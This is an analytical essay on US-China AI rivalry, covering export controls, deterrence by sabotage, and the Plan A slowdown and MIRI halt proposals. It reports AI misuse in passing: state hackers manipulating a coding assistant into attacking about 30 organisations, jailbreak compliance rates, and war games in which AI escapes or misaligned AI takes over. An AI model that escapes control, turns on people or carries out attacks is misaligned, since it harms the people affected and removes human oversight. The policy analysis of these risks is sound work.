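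The best evidence so far comes from computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws on its own. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, the makers of the Firefox browser used the model to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone fixed the flaws.

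That kind of advantage lasts until defenders catch up or the rival has a similar model. Amodei's image assumes a three-year gap, but the actual gap is seven or eight months. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capability the leader would be ahead in, by how much and for how long, and points out that drones also require minerals, factories and trained units. Senate testimony from Anthropic's own head of national security strengthens this objection. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told a subcommittee that China's manufacturing and defence industry is more than twice the size of America's and its shipbuilding capacity more than 200 times as large. With that much industry, China would be hard to dominate even if its models were only second best.

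A lead of months could still be decisive if AI speeds up its own development. A leader whose research suddenly ran five times faster would make more than three years of ordinary progress in eight months. Amodei thinks this speedup began at several companies in the summer of 2026. But Anthropic also rejects the idea of a finish line and expects the contest for advantage to continue. If so, the winner's advantage is smaller than the comparison with swordsmen implies, and the leader gives up less by making a deal.

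### Misuse and cheating

The evidence that Beijing would misuse advanced AI is stronger. Anthropic cites facial recognition and mass surveillance in Xinjiang, sales of similar technology to other autocrats, and the Chinese military's use of DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Chhabra described a campaign from September 2025 in which, by Anthropic's assessment, Chinese state hackers manipulated its coding tool into attacking about 30 organisations. The AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. But the hackers used an American model, so keeping Chinese models behind would not have stopped them.

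A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, objects that authoritarian rule is internal to a country and doesn't by itself threaten others. This is generally true, but the hacking and the surveillance exports cross borders. A better objection is that Beijing doesn't need the leading model to misuse AI, since a model seven months behind the frontier is good enough for censorship.

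Anthropic's complaint that Chinese laboratories are careless about safety has similar limits. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When US government testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, while American models complied with 8%. These figures are alarming, but they would be just as alarming if China stayed in second place, and they support shared safety tests as much as a longer lead.

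Amodei has argued that no authority above the two governments can stop either from cheating on a deal. He told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that a single law can bind every American AI company, whereas the United States and China live in something close to anarchy. He guessed that treaties might make things 10% safer, which he thought worth having. He thought both governments would give up more only if they saw compelling evidence of a danger to civilisation, and he told people who wanted a pause that their first task should be to produce that evidence.

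Those who expect China to cheat on a deal can point to how Chinese companies treat American rules. US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. American companies also accuse Chinese ones of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports that the alleged distillation involved 16 million interactions through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

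However, Beijing never agreed to these rules, which exist to hold it back, so breaking them is weak evidence about whether it would keep an agreement it had signed for its own benefit. The smuggling does show that large amounts of hardware can disappear from view, which would be a serious problem for inspectors whatever Beijing intended. The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin says in CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* that one of the biggest misunderstandings about AI in the two countries is the claim that China would carry on if America slowed down.

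### What export controls have achieved

American pressure hurts China most when it targets chips, because China has nearly everything else it needs for advanced AI. Chhabra testified that China added over 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, more than ten times what the United States added, and that it trains far more scientists and engineers. But the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and he thought American companies probably made around a hundred times as many. China also cannot legally buy the most advanced chip-making machines, which only the Dutch company ASML produces. In an analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei's projected output of computing power falls to 2% of Nvidia's in 2027.

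The effect on Chinese models is much smaller. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model to date. scaling01 reports that on 35 benchmarks published by Moonshot, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose the benchmarks, so they probably favor its model. Still, China has only a seventh of America's compute. If the compute behind leading models grows about fourfold a year, that shortage might be expected to put Chinese models roughly 17 months behind, more than double the observed gap. Good engineering, rented computing and distillation help explain the difference, but nobody has convincingly measured how much each contributes.

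Chhabra asked the senators where the United States would be without the controls. No one can observe that, but some of the best evidence comes from Chinese executives, several of whom have named the shortage of advanced chips as their main constraint. They have less reason than American officials to exaggerate the controls' success. It is fair to conclude that the controls have slowed Chinese AI but haven't produced a growing US lead in the models themselves.

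Part of the reason is that the US government has kept changing its policy. The first rules restricted chips that combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia made a version for China with slower connections, and engineers found ways to train models on it anyway. The government closed that gap in 2023. It halted sales of a weaker chip, the H20, in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In his December 2025 testimony, Chhabra urged the administration not to allow sales of the more powerful H200, but Trump announced within a week that he would. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Yet Kessler told Congress in July 2026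 that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

Renting chips was a bigger gap in the rules. Anthropic cites press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia, which was lawful because the rules covered selling chips but not using them remotely. The November 2026 rule closed this gap by treating remote access to powerful chips as an export. Providers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or cut off the affected customers.

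AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of data from the chip research firm of that name, reports that $12.58 billion in cloud business has been delayed or cancelled since the rule, and that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had reached China. If these were all H100s, each using about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and networking, there would be about 1.1 million of them, well above Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling but within its range. The firm expects Chinese companies to move training to machines in China and serve customers from machines abroad, so the rule may make the smuggled chips more valuable.

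Whether the controls are wise in the long run depends on when the decisive period comes. Amodei told ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but that this hardly mattered because the balance of power would be settled by 2030 at the latest. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* disputes the assumption that only a short window counts. If the window is longer than Amodei thinks, the controls will have helped create a Chinese supply chain that Washington cannot influence. That would also weaken future agreements, because control over chips is one of the few ways the United States can enforce a limit on compute.

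### How much time a lead buys

The most original argument for keeping a US lead is that it would serve safety. Amodei argued in the ChinaTalk interview that neither country could act cautiously if the two were evenly matched. With a two-year lead, the United States could spend six months making its systems safe and still be 18 months ahead. Export controls make this possible because they widen the gap without requiring American companies to go faster.

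When Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, he kept the same limit. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), a hostile reply, quotes him as wanting any slowdown to be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes. If a slowdown outlasted that lead, he expects that Chinese projects would pull ahead, take the risks that American companies had avoided and, if they survived them, dominate democracies militarily.

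In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Using a quarter of the current US lead to slow down, as in his earlier example, would add about two months, and using all of it would add less than a year. Anthropic hopes that stricter policies could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, but a slowdown of one or two years would use up all or most of that. If Amodei is right about how much extra time is needed, the United States probably can't get it without China's cooperation, which is the third and last step of his plan.

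Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the rules safety advocates propose, such as testing and reporting, would slow American companies' progress by perhaps 1% or 2%. The United States has about ten times China's compute, so it could easily stay ahead despite that slowdown. This is a good answer to the claim that every safety law helps China, but it doesn't apply to a year-long delay.

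The other argument is that followers slow down when the leader does. In *America First*, mtslive suggests that pacing American laboratories would also slow the open models that learn from them, but admits this is speculation. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and stops advancing for six. If Chinese progress is independent, the lead falls to two months. If half of that progress depends on American models, Chinese companies advance by only three months, and the lead falls to five. So if Anthropic's complaints about distillation are right, a slowdown would shrink the lead less than Amodei fears. If Washington stopped distillation, the lead would grow at first, but each later month of restraint would then shrink it by more.

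A lead also protects people only from the leader's mistakes. If an American company spends six months making its system safe and a careless Chinese company finishes its own a few months later, the danger returns. The leader would have to share its safety methods, stop the second project or defend the world against it. Amodei has said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's methods, but methods that slow a company down may not appeal to one trying to catch up.

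Bauschard points out a deeper problem, which is that Amodei warns in his writing on safety that AI may escape human control, but in his writing on China assumes that whichever state builds the same systems will control them. Aschenbrenner had the same difficulty, since he described control of much smarter systems as an unsolved problem and said that failure could be catastrophic. Building such a system first would not be a victory for either country if nobody controlled it. Amodei replies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, that careful developers can make it very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The reply is coherent, but it relies on careful developers having enough time, and how much time they have depends on the lead.

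### A lead as bargaining power

Some people who want a US lead reject a deal at any point. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects even to Amodei's limited slowdown and agrees with Trump's posts about the need to win. Others want a lead first and a deal afterwards. Aschenbrenner proposed that once American victory was clear, Washington should offer Beijing non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits if Beijing accepted limits on the technology. Anthropic expects safety talks to go best when the United States has a large advantage, and according to the economics blog Noahpinion, Beijing is much more likely to cooperate if the United States is comfortably ahead.

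A large American lead could make a pause easier to agree on, since a country that expects to lose has reason to welcome limits on the winner, and a government that is barely ahead will worry more about being overtaken during a pause. But in Roussel and colleagues' model, a bigger American lead makes Beijing less willing to pause. Beijing would see a pause that froze the current ranking as a commitment to stay second.

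Beijing would therefore want something in return, most obviously chips, which lead-first advocates are determined to withhold. Amodei proposes that democracies form a coalition, share chips within it and admit other countries that meet its standards. One standard is rejecting AI-powered repression, which the Communist Party would surely take as a demand to change how it governs. China's response to his September essay suggests how Beijing would receive such an offer. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that the commerce ministry saw further proof of a pursuit of "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while trying to widen the lead over it.

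It is doubtful that Washington would be willing to make a deal, for a different reason. In the model, the Frontrunner can still expect to win after a pause, but it would lose that chance if a halt ruled out superintelligence. The stronger the United States became, the more easily a president could ask why he should concede anything. Advocates of a lead also rarely say at what point they would stop and negotiate. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months but does not commit to a deal once that lead is reached, and it forecasts that transformative AI would arrive at about the same time.

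China would also find it hard to trust a US promise of non-interference. If superintelligence is as decisive as Aschenbrenner believes, nothing could force its American owners to keep that promise. Beijing would need its compensation before the US had superintelligence, perhaps as computing power on Chinese soil or a say in how fast American projects proceed. A lead-first policy could end in an agreement if Washington named both a trigger for talks and compensation of this kind. Without them, the policy is hard to distinguish from one of never making a deal.

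### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, describe a third possibility. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. They argue that a state bidding for AI dominance can expect its rivals to disable the project, with measures ranging from spying and covert interference to open cyberattacks and then physical strikes on data centres. The bid then stops being worthwhile, because rivals would not let it succeed. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this already describes the situation fairly well, since data centres are large, conspicuous and hard to protect.

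The threat of sabotage requires neither trust nor agreement about which danger is worse, because a rival has reason to stop the project whether it expects the builders to control their system or lose control of it. Suppose a government sees a 30% chance that a foreign project will end in a loss of 100 units, and thinks sabotage has a 50% chance of preventing that. Sabotage then reduces its expected loss by 15 units, and the government will act if it expects to lose less than that from retaliation. The expected loss might be below 15 for a quiet cyber operation, but probably not for a missile attack on a nuclear power.

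The threat of sabotage can keep the peace only if each government notices a dangerous project in time and knows roughly what would provoke the other. Sabotage also has to set the project back by more than a few weeks, and the response to it has to stay limited. Each of these conditions is doubtful. A model can become dangerous without anything as visible as a test explosion, and an important advance may be an idea that satellites can't detect. Companies can copy a model to other sites or spread its training among many data centres. AI that is good at finding software flaws can also help its owners repair them, so the leader may have reason to rush to the point where sabotage no longer works.

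The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also imperfect. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas here a government would have to strike first, based on a forecast, at a project that had not yet harmed anyone. A false alarm could start the war that the policy was meant to prevent. Brakel thinks China and Russia would probably take pre-emptive military action if they saw that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage, and he considers this a strong argument for cooperation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have the same fear, but hope it will deter every country from seeking such an advantage.

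Either way, deterrence weakens the argument for putting the lead first, because a longer American lead gives Beijing more reason to attack while it still can. Nor can deterrence fully replace an agreement. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend stabilising the standoff by clarifying which actions would bring which response, building data centres far from cities and giving rivals some view of what happens inside them. Negotiators would need much of the same information to verify a slowdown, and the threat of sabotage could then help enforce it.

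## Two draft agreements: a verified slowdown and a halt

Two American groups have published detailed proposals for what an agreement could contain. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario in which the United States and China slow AI down together and nobody builds superintelligence until 2040. In November 2025 four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), best known for its warnings that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, published a draft treaty that would halt work towards it, perhaps for decades. Both groups fear losing control of AI more than they fear China, which affects the concessions they consider acceptable. But their proposals are specific enough to show what each government would gain and what it would have to give up.

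### Plan A

Kokotajlo's team previously wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast that ended in either human extinction or permanent rule by a few people. The team calls its new scenario, "AI 2040: Plan A", a recommendation, not a prediction, in the AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*.

In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the winner makes a deal with Beijing in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. AI then improves at a pace that both governments control. Around 2035, they pause development once AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts, but faster and cheaper. Vast numbers of these systems work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue what people want, and development resumes in 2040. If the problem is unsolved by then, the pause can continue.

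The deal has four principles: buy time, make research public, spread AI widely and keep the progress reversible. All four depend on knowing where the chips are. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains how the two governments would find out. Only a few companies design AI chips and a few factories make them, so Washington and Beijing would order these firms to supply only licensed customers, and both would send auditors to check. Sales records and heavy electricity use would reveal most of the chips already in service. Their owners would then move them to inspected data centres, called "whitesites", where monitoring equipment would show each government what the other's chips were doing.

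Alexander thinks the equipment would take one or two years to get ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by researchers at Oxford, similarly concluded that governments could check rules for data centres within a few years if they tried hard. According to 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add between 0.1% and 1% to the price of each new data centre, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion site.

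The AI Futures Project estimates that this search would find 98.5% of existing chips. Alexander applies the figure to China's chips as well as the world's, but the share found in China could be lower. China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, so if the missing 1.5% were all in China, they would be about 15% of the Chinese total.

For both governments, the loss of secrecy would be a bigger burden than the expense of inspections. Washington would have to let Chinese auditors into some of the most valuable buildings American companies own. Beijing would have to account for smuggled chips, and Kokotajlo worries that it couldn't even if it wanted to, because perhaps nobody in the Chinese government knows where they all are. If it couldn't, American officials would suspect a secret project, and a deal both sides wanted could fail. Kokotajlo favors either enforcing the export controls properly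 or repealing them.

### What each side would trade

Buying time means banning runaway progress in which AI builds its own successors, so Washington would give up its best chance of a decisive lead. To a security official who isn't worried about losing control of AI, Kokotajlo stresses the dangers of a seizure of power at home and a preventive war, both of which Katzke and Futerman also raised.

Beijing would escape a contest it seems to be losing, and Alexander calls the result an enforced tie. But Kokotajlo doubts that Chinese leaders see it that way yet. He thinks they don't take loss of control very seriously and expect to win in the long run. While they hold both views, he thinks, they probably won't want a deal. They might change their minds if they came to see the danger, or if they realised that America's compute would keep it ahead until superintelligence arrived.

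Kokotajlo leaned towards thinking the United States was less likely than China to want a deal, because a country in the lead tends to think things are going fine. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the leader pauses more readily, but it keeps its lead after the pause, whereas under Plan A it gives part of that lead away.

It does so through the rule on open research, which would have companies publish how they design and train frontier models, along with running logs of what their research data centres were doing. Customers' conversations would stay private, and companies could keep their models' weights (the files needed to run a copy) secret. Outside scientists and commercial rivals could then spot a dangerous experiment, or a model built to serve its owner's politics, much faster than a government auditor who visits once a month. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would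 be nice* sums up the attraction in its subtitle, "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that".

Chinese companies would also learn how the best American models work. Kokotajlo calls this a serious concession, and thinks it may persuade Beijing to sign. How much Washington would lose depends on how secret the methods are now. He assumes that Chinese intelligence has already penetrated the American companies, so Washington would be giving up secrets it had mostly lost. If he is wrong, it would give up a lead of seven or eight months. Chinese companies have less to hide, since they already release many of their models, but the Communist Party may not like foreigners and its own citizens reading the logs.

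In return, the United States would keep its advantage in compute, and the agreement would lock in part of it. The agreement would let companies in several countries catch up in model quality, but American companies could still run more copies of their models. China would reach parity in knowledge but remain second in hardware.

The plan also caps economic growth. In the scenario, output is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and governments use tradable compute permits to limit growth to one doubling a year. Alexander explains that if two equal economies grew by 150% and 100% a year, the faster one would be about nine times as large as the other after a decade and could crush it. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have jobs, and the rest live on a public dividend.

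Many readers find these numbers hard to believe. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* surveys the objections, thinks the growth forecasts are optimistic but that slower growth wouldn't much change the plan's recommendations. Slower growth would matter in the negotiations, though, because Alexander's case for the deal is that AI will create enough wealth to satisfy everyone. With less wealth to share, each government has less to gain by compromising.

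### Making progress reversible

Even if the deal worked for years, it could leave the world worse off when it ended. Companies would have kept building data centres, perhaps raising the world's compute tenfold or a hundredfold, and a race that would have taken a year in 2029 might then take a month. To address this, Plan A proposes letting each country destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal.

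One way is to design chips that stop working unless they keep receiving a code from the rival government. Another is for each country to build its new data centres near the other, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. This is cruder but harder to cheat. If the deal collapsed, each side's troops could seize the other's sites without firing missiles at a city. Kokotajlo is open to other hosts and expects that some country would accept in exchange for money or influence over AI.

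The arrangement is less even than it looks, because Washington's concession would be permanent, while much of Beijing's would lapse with the agreement. Destroying the new data centres would restore the hardware balance of 2029, when the United States was ahead, but Chinese engineers would keep what they had by then learned from American research.

The researcher Tom Davidson doubts that the threat would deter anyone. A country under nuclear attack has little left to lose by firing back, but here the injured country could save its own data centres by doing nothing. Suppose that by acting it would lose data centres worth 40 units but avert a possible loss of 100. It should act only if it thinks the larger loss is more than 40% likely. As its economy came to rely on AI, its data centres might become worth 70 units, which would raise that threshold to 70%.

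Kokotajlo accepts that a country might assume its rivals are bluffing and go ahead. He wants destruction to be so expensive that nobody threatens it over a tariff, but argues that rivals would still resort to it against something that terrified them. His answer is weaker for a danger that governments underestimate. He worries most about the plan because regulators might approve something deadly if the company makes a convincing case that it is safe.

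Davidson would rather restrict the building of data centres and let methods improve. If that deal broke down, both countries would need years to build the hardware for rapid AI development. Kokotajlo thinks this is a reasonable alternative, but prefers his own version because nobody can uninvent a method, and because extra compute would let developers use safer but less efficient designs.

### The authors' odds and second thoughts

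The AI Futures Project gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if such a plan is adopted. Combining these estimates gives a 4–17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids total catastrophe. A member of the team, replying to readers of Mowshowitz's survey, gave about a 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously weaken before 2040.

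The 15% figure makes the deal attractive only to people who think racing is much worse. Kokotajlo does, because he believes AI systems would more likely than not turn against people under present conditions.

His team has also run about ten war games that began with both governments already wanting a deal. These went better on average than about 90 that began with a race, but some still ended badly. Kokotajlo recalls that in roughly two of them, the governments restricted compute without opening up research. They learned little about alignment in several years, then a new administration lifted the limits and misaligned AI took over. In another, the alignment work succeeded, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi. Because the players were guessing how governments behave, the games are more useful for finding weak points than for estimating odds.

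Kokotajlo told Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040* in August 2026 that he regretted writing a scenario in which nothing important happens until there is a deal with China. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask Beijing to match it. Beijing would take the offer more seriously from a government that had already made a sacrifice, and Americans who want AI regulated mostly have reasons other than China.

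As a first step, he suggests that AI companies spend at least 80% of their compute on serving customers and at most 20% on research and training. Research and training now take perhaps half. He guesses that this would slow American progress by 25–50%. With seven times China's compute, the United States would still have almost three times as much for research if Chinese companies kept spending half of theirs on it. Like mtslive, he expects Chinese progress to slow as well. He admits this proposal is off the cuff, but it would give up less than Plan A, and Congress could reverse it.

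### A treaty to halt

The MIRI treaty is based on a more pessimistic view of what a decade of research could achieve. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody knows how to align superintelligence and that counting on early AI systems to work it out would be reckless. They would therefore stop development before AI could automate AI research.

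The treaty limits training runs by the number of floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, they use. It prohibits runs of more than 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs of between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the limit. Existing models could stay in service.

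Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they would reach the lower limit in 18 days and the upper one in about five years. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to them.

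The hardest clause for both countries to accept may be the ban on research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues dislike it too, but without it a cap on computing power soon becomes ineffective. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in five years a permitted training run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10^26 today. A single invention can also bring years' worth of this reduction at once, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did.

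They think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and spying. Washington would have to forbid American scientists to pursue and publish some of their ideas, as it already does in parts of nuclear physics. Beijing is more used to controlling what its scientists do. But a Chinese researcher who reported a secret project would run a greater risk than an American one, so Washington would probably learn less from whistleblowers than Beijing would.

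The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that governs the treaty and can admit other powers. A separate technical body would coordinate the inspections. China would gain an equal say over a technology in which it is behind, and the United States would presumably need China's agreement to change the limits.

The United States and China would also have to police AI development in other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States could gain about six months by pausing alone before a Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by only the two countries would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Countries outside the treaty could not obtain AI chips. If one tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would first impose sanctions and then take whatever action they thought necessary to disrupt the project. Washington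 and Beijing would each be promising to help stop any such programme, including an ally's, or at least not to stand in the way.

The halt has no end date. Members might lift it once alignment researchers had a long record of success, experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence, controls on misuse were strong, and an internationally monitored project was ready to proceed carefully. Leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. All of these conditions are open to dispute, which helps whichever government prefers to keep the halt. Scher and colleagues accept that a leader might have to weigh the risk that a covert project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence first.

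They acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI, would hurt companies and financial markets, could expose secrets to inspectors, and "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". American companies could keep selling the better models they already have, so the lead wouldn't disappear immediately, but they could no longer extend it. Their larger stock of chips would be useful only for running existing systems and training small ones. China would give up its hope of overtaking the US and any plan to build its economy around stronger models. In exchange, neither country would have to fear that the other was about to get superintelligence.

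The draft is also dated, because it was meant to take effect before AI could do much AI research. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that AI was already writing huge amounts of code at Anthropic and OpenAI. Scher and colleagues wrote that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as what they train. A treaty signed now would probably need more intrusive inspections than their draft provides for.

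| | Plan A | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Build superintelligence slowly and safely | Prevent superintelligence until it can be built safely |
| Limits | A shared ceiling on capability that rises in steps, then a pause at the level of top experts | No training above 10^24 operations, and no research towards superintelligence |
| Duration | 2029 to about 2040, or longer if alignment is unsolved | Open-ended, possibly decades |
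| Inspection | Auditors and monitoring devices in data centres, plus public research logs | Monitored chips, interviews with researchers, whistleblowers and intelligence work |
| Response to breakout | Diplomatic pressure, then destruction of the data centres built since the deal | Sanctions, then action to disrupt the project |
| What Washington loses | Its lead in methods and its chance of winning outright | Its technological lead and the profits from stronger models |
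| What Beijing loses | Its secrecy and its chance of overtaking in compute | Its chance of overtaking at all and its freedom to pursue stronger AI |

Alexander and Kokotajlo prefer a slowdown to a halt mainly because they expect any agreement to break down eventually, so they want it to achieve something first. Their scenario includes a full shutdown, "Plan S", which a member of the AI Futures Project, replying to readers, called a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A. Kokotajlo would favor a halt instead if he were convinced that a stable deal could last for decades.

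### Would either government sign?

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that a shared danger doesn't settle which country comes out ahead. Plan A attracts Beijing by giving it American methods and time to catch up, the terms Washington is most likely to reject. A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. A commentator in Mowshowitz's survey thinks China might accept equality in AI but would never accept a text that made American superiority official. Mowshowitz replies that if so, there may be no terms both countries would accept.

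Kokotajlo's answer is that negotiators can adjust the terms until both sides are content. That works only if some terms are better for both sides than racing, which depends on how dangerous they think a race is. Suppose the benefits of superintelligence are worth 100 units and the winner of a race takes them all. Washington thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, and Beijing thinks its own chance is 50%. If there were no risk of catastrophe, they would demand 80 and 50 units, which add up to more than 100. If both see a risk *q* that a race ends in a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing, their demands fall to 80(1 − *q*) and 50(1 − *q*). An agreement with Plan A's own 15% risk would leave 85 units to divide on average, enough to meet both demands if *q* is above about 35%. Friedman is therefore right about governments that see little danger, and Kokotajlo is right about governments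 that see as much as he does, provided they can find a way to divide the gains.

Scher and colleagues acknowledged that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They believe leaders who understood the risk would act, since even a 10% chance of extinction is far above what regulators tolerate in nuclear power. But a leader can accept that figure and still doubt that the rival would honour a treaty. Both plans also require each government to do something it has never done. Washington would have to let a rival help decide what its leading industry may build, and Beijing would have to open its data centres to American inspectors.

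Kokotajlo grants that any major deal with China is unlikely, and so is research as open as he wants, but he replies that governments can change course very quickly. He points to the Trump administration, which had opposed almost all AI regulation and then ordered a halt to the release of a Claude model when it feared that users could get around the model's safeguards. He also notes that after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in the Second World War, the Soviets and the United States went from hostility to constant military coordination. Neither example fully supports his case. The order restricted a single American company and required nothing of a foreign power, and the wartime allies were fighting an enemy whose armies everyone could see.

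In his war games, the players representing Washington and Beijing quite often agreed to shut down their data centres, but usually after an AI had already escaped.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted an earlier stage of the politics. He argued that presidential candidates don't naturally think of AI and China as one problem, and that if voters came to hate AI companies, a candidate could promise to nationalise them, which is simpler than a treaty. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who criticised a draft of the plan, also thought that domestic quarrels over AI might drive policy more than rivalry with China does. Kokotajlo largely agreed, which is partly why he now puts domestic regulation first.

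Other opponents object to how the agreements would be enforced. Several compared chip tracking to an Orwellian state, and Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Plan A is easier to defend on this point than MIRI's draft, because about 99% of the compute that matters is in large data centres and nobody would need to search a laptop. MIRI's limit of 16 chips would affect small companies and university laboratories, and its research ban would require governments to track individual scientists. Scher and colleagues concede that officials could abuse such powers, but think a few people in sole control of superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom.

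Both groups have also proposed steps that governments could take before they are ready for a full agreement. MIRI's staged version starts with transparency and confidence-building measures, and Kokotajlo wants money for monitoring devices, a record of where chips are, protection for whistleblowers and more technical staff in government. The US could start on most of this without China's consent. If leaders then changed their minds in a crisis, they would already have working equipment for inspecting data centres and wouldn't have to wait a year or two for it.

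## How long a pause can hold between rivals who distrust each other

Even if Washington and Beijing agreed on terms like Plan A's, and both preferred a pause to a race, the pause could still fail. Either government might train a forbidden model in secret, and neither can guarantee that it will still want the pause in three years. Inspections would ease the fear of cheating, but they would also reveal some of each side's secrets to the other.

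### Promises, cheating and secrets

Political scientists call it a commitment problem when a state sincerely makes a promise that it will later have reason to break. An American president who signs a pause can't bind the next one, and Xi can't be sure how he would react if his engineers offered him a breakthrough. No court can enforce the deal. Even if both governments are completely honest when they sign, each can doubt what the other will do once its circumstances, and perhaps its leaders, have changed. If both sides expect China to be stronger later, for example, Washington may prefer to race now while its chances are better.

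In a 2026 book, the political scientist Jane Vaynman argues that uncertainty from leadership transitions or social unrest can make arms control possible. Governments that used to expect deception may then take a calculated risk on an agreement, provided it comes with intensive verification.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) finds that the usual explanation for why rivals so rarely limit their weapons, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting the other side inspect. In the paper's model, one state may arm, and the other watches and can respond by arming itself or attacking. Inspections have to catch cheating often enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the watching state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal.

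Suppose inspectors need at least a 60% chance of catching a violation to deter it, but any access that gives them more than a 40% chance would also show them how to cripple the other side's defences. Then no level of inspection works, even though both states would gain from a deal. If a less revealing method raised the safe limit to 70%, any chance of detection between 60% and 70% would work. Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections exposed nothing useful, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

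Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended these programmes by 1996, but it obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the Special Security Office, which concealed weapons work and also guarded Saddam. He had reason to fear inspections, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier teams while Washington was helping his opponents. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war if inspections had posed no danger to the regime. That is hard to establish from one case, and Iraq did plan to restart its programmes once sanctions ended.

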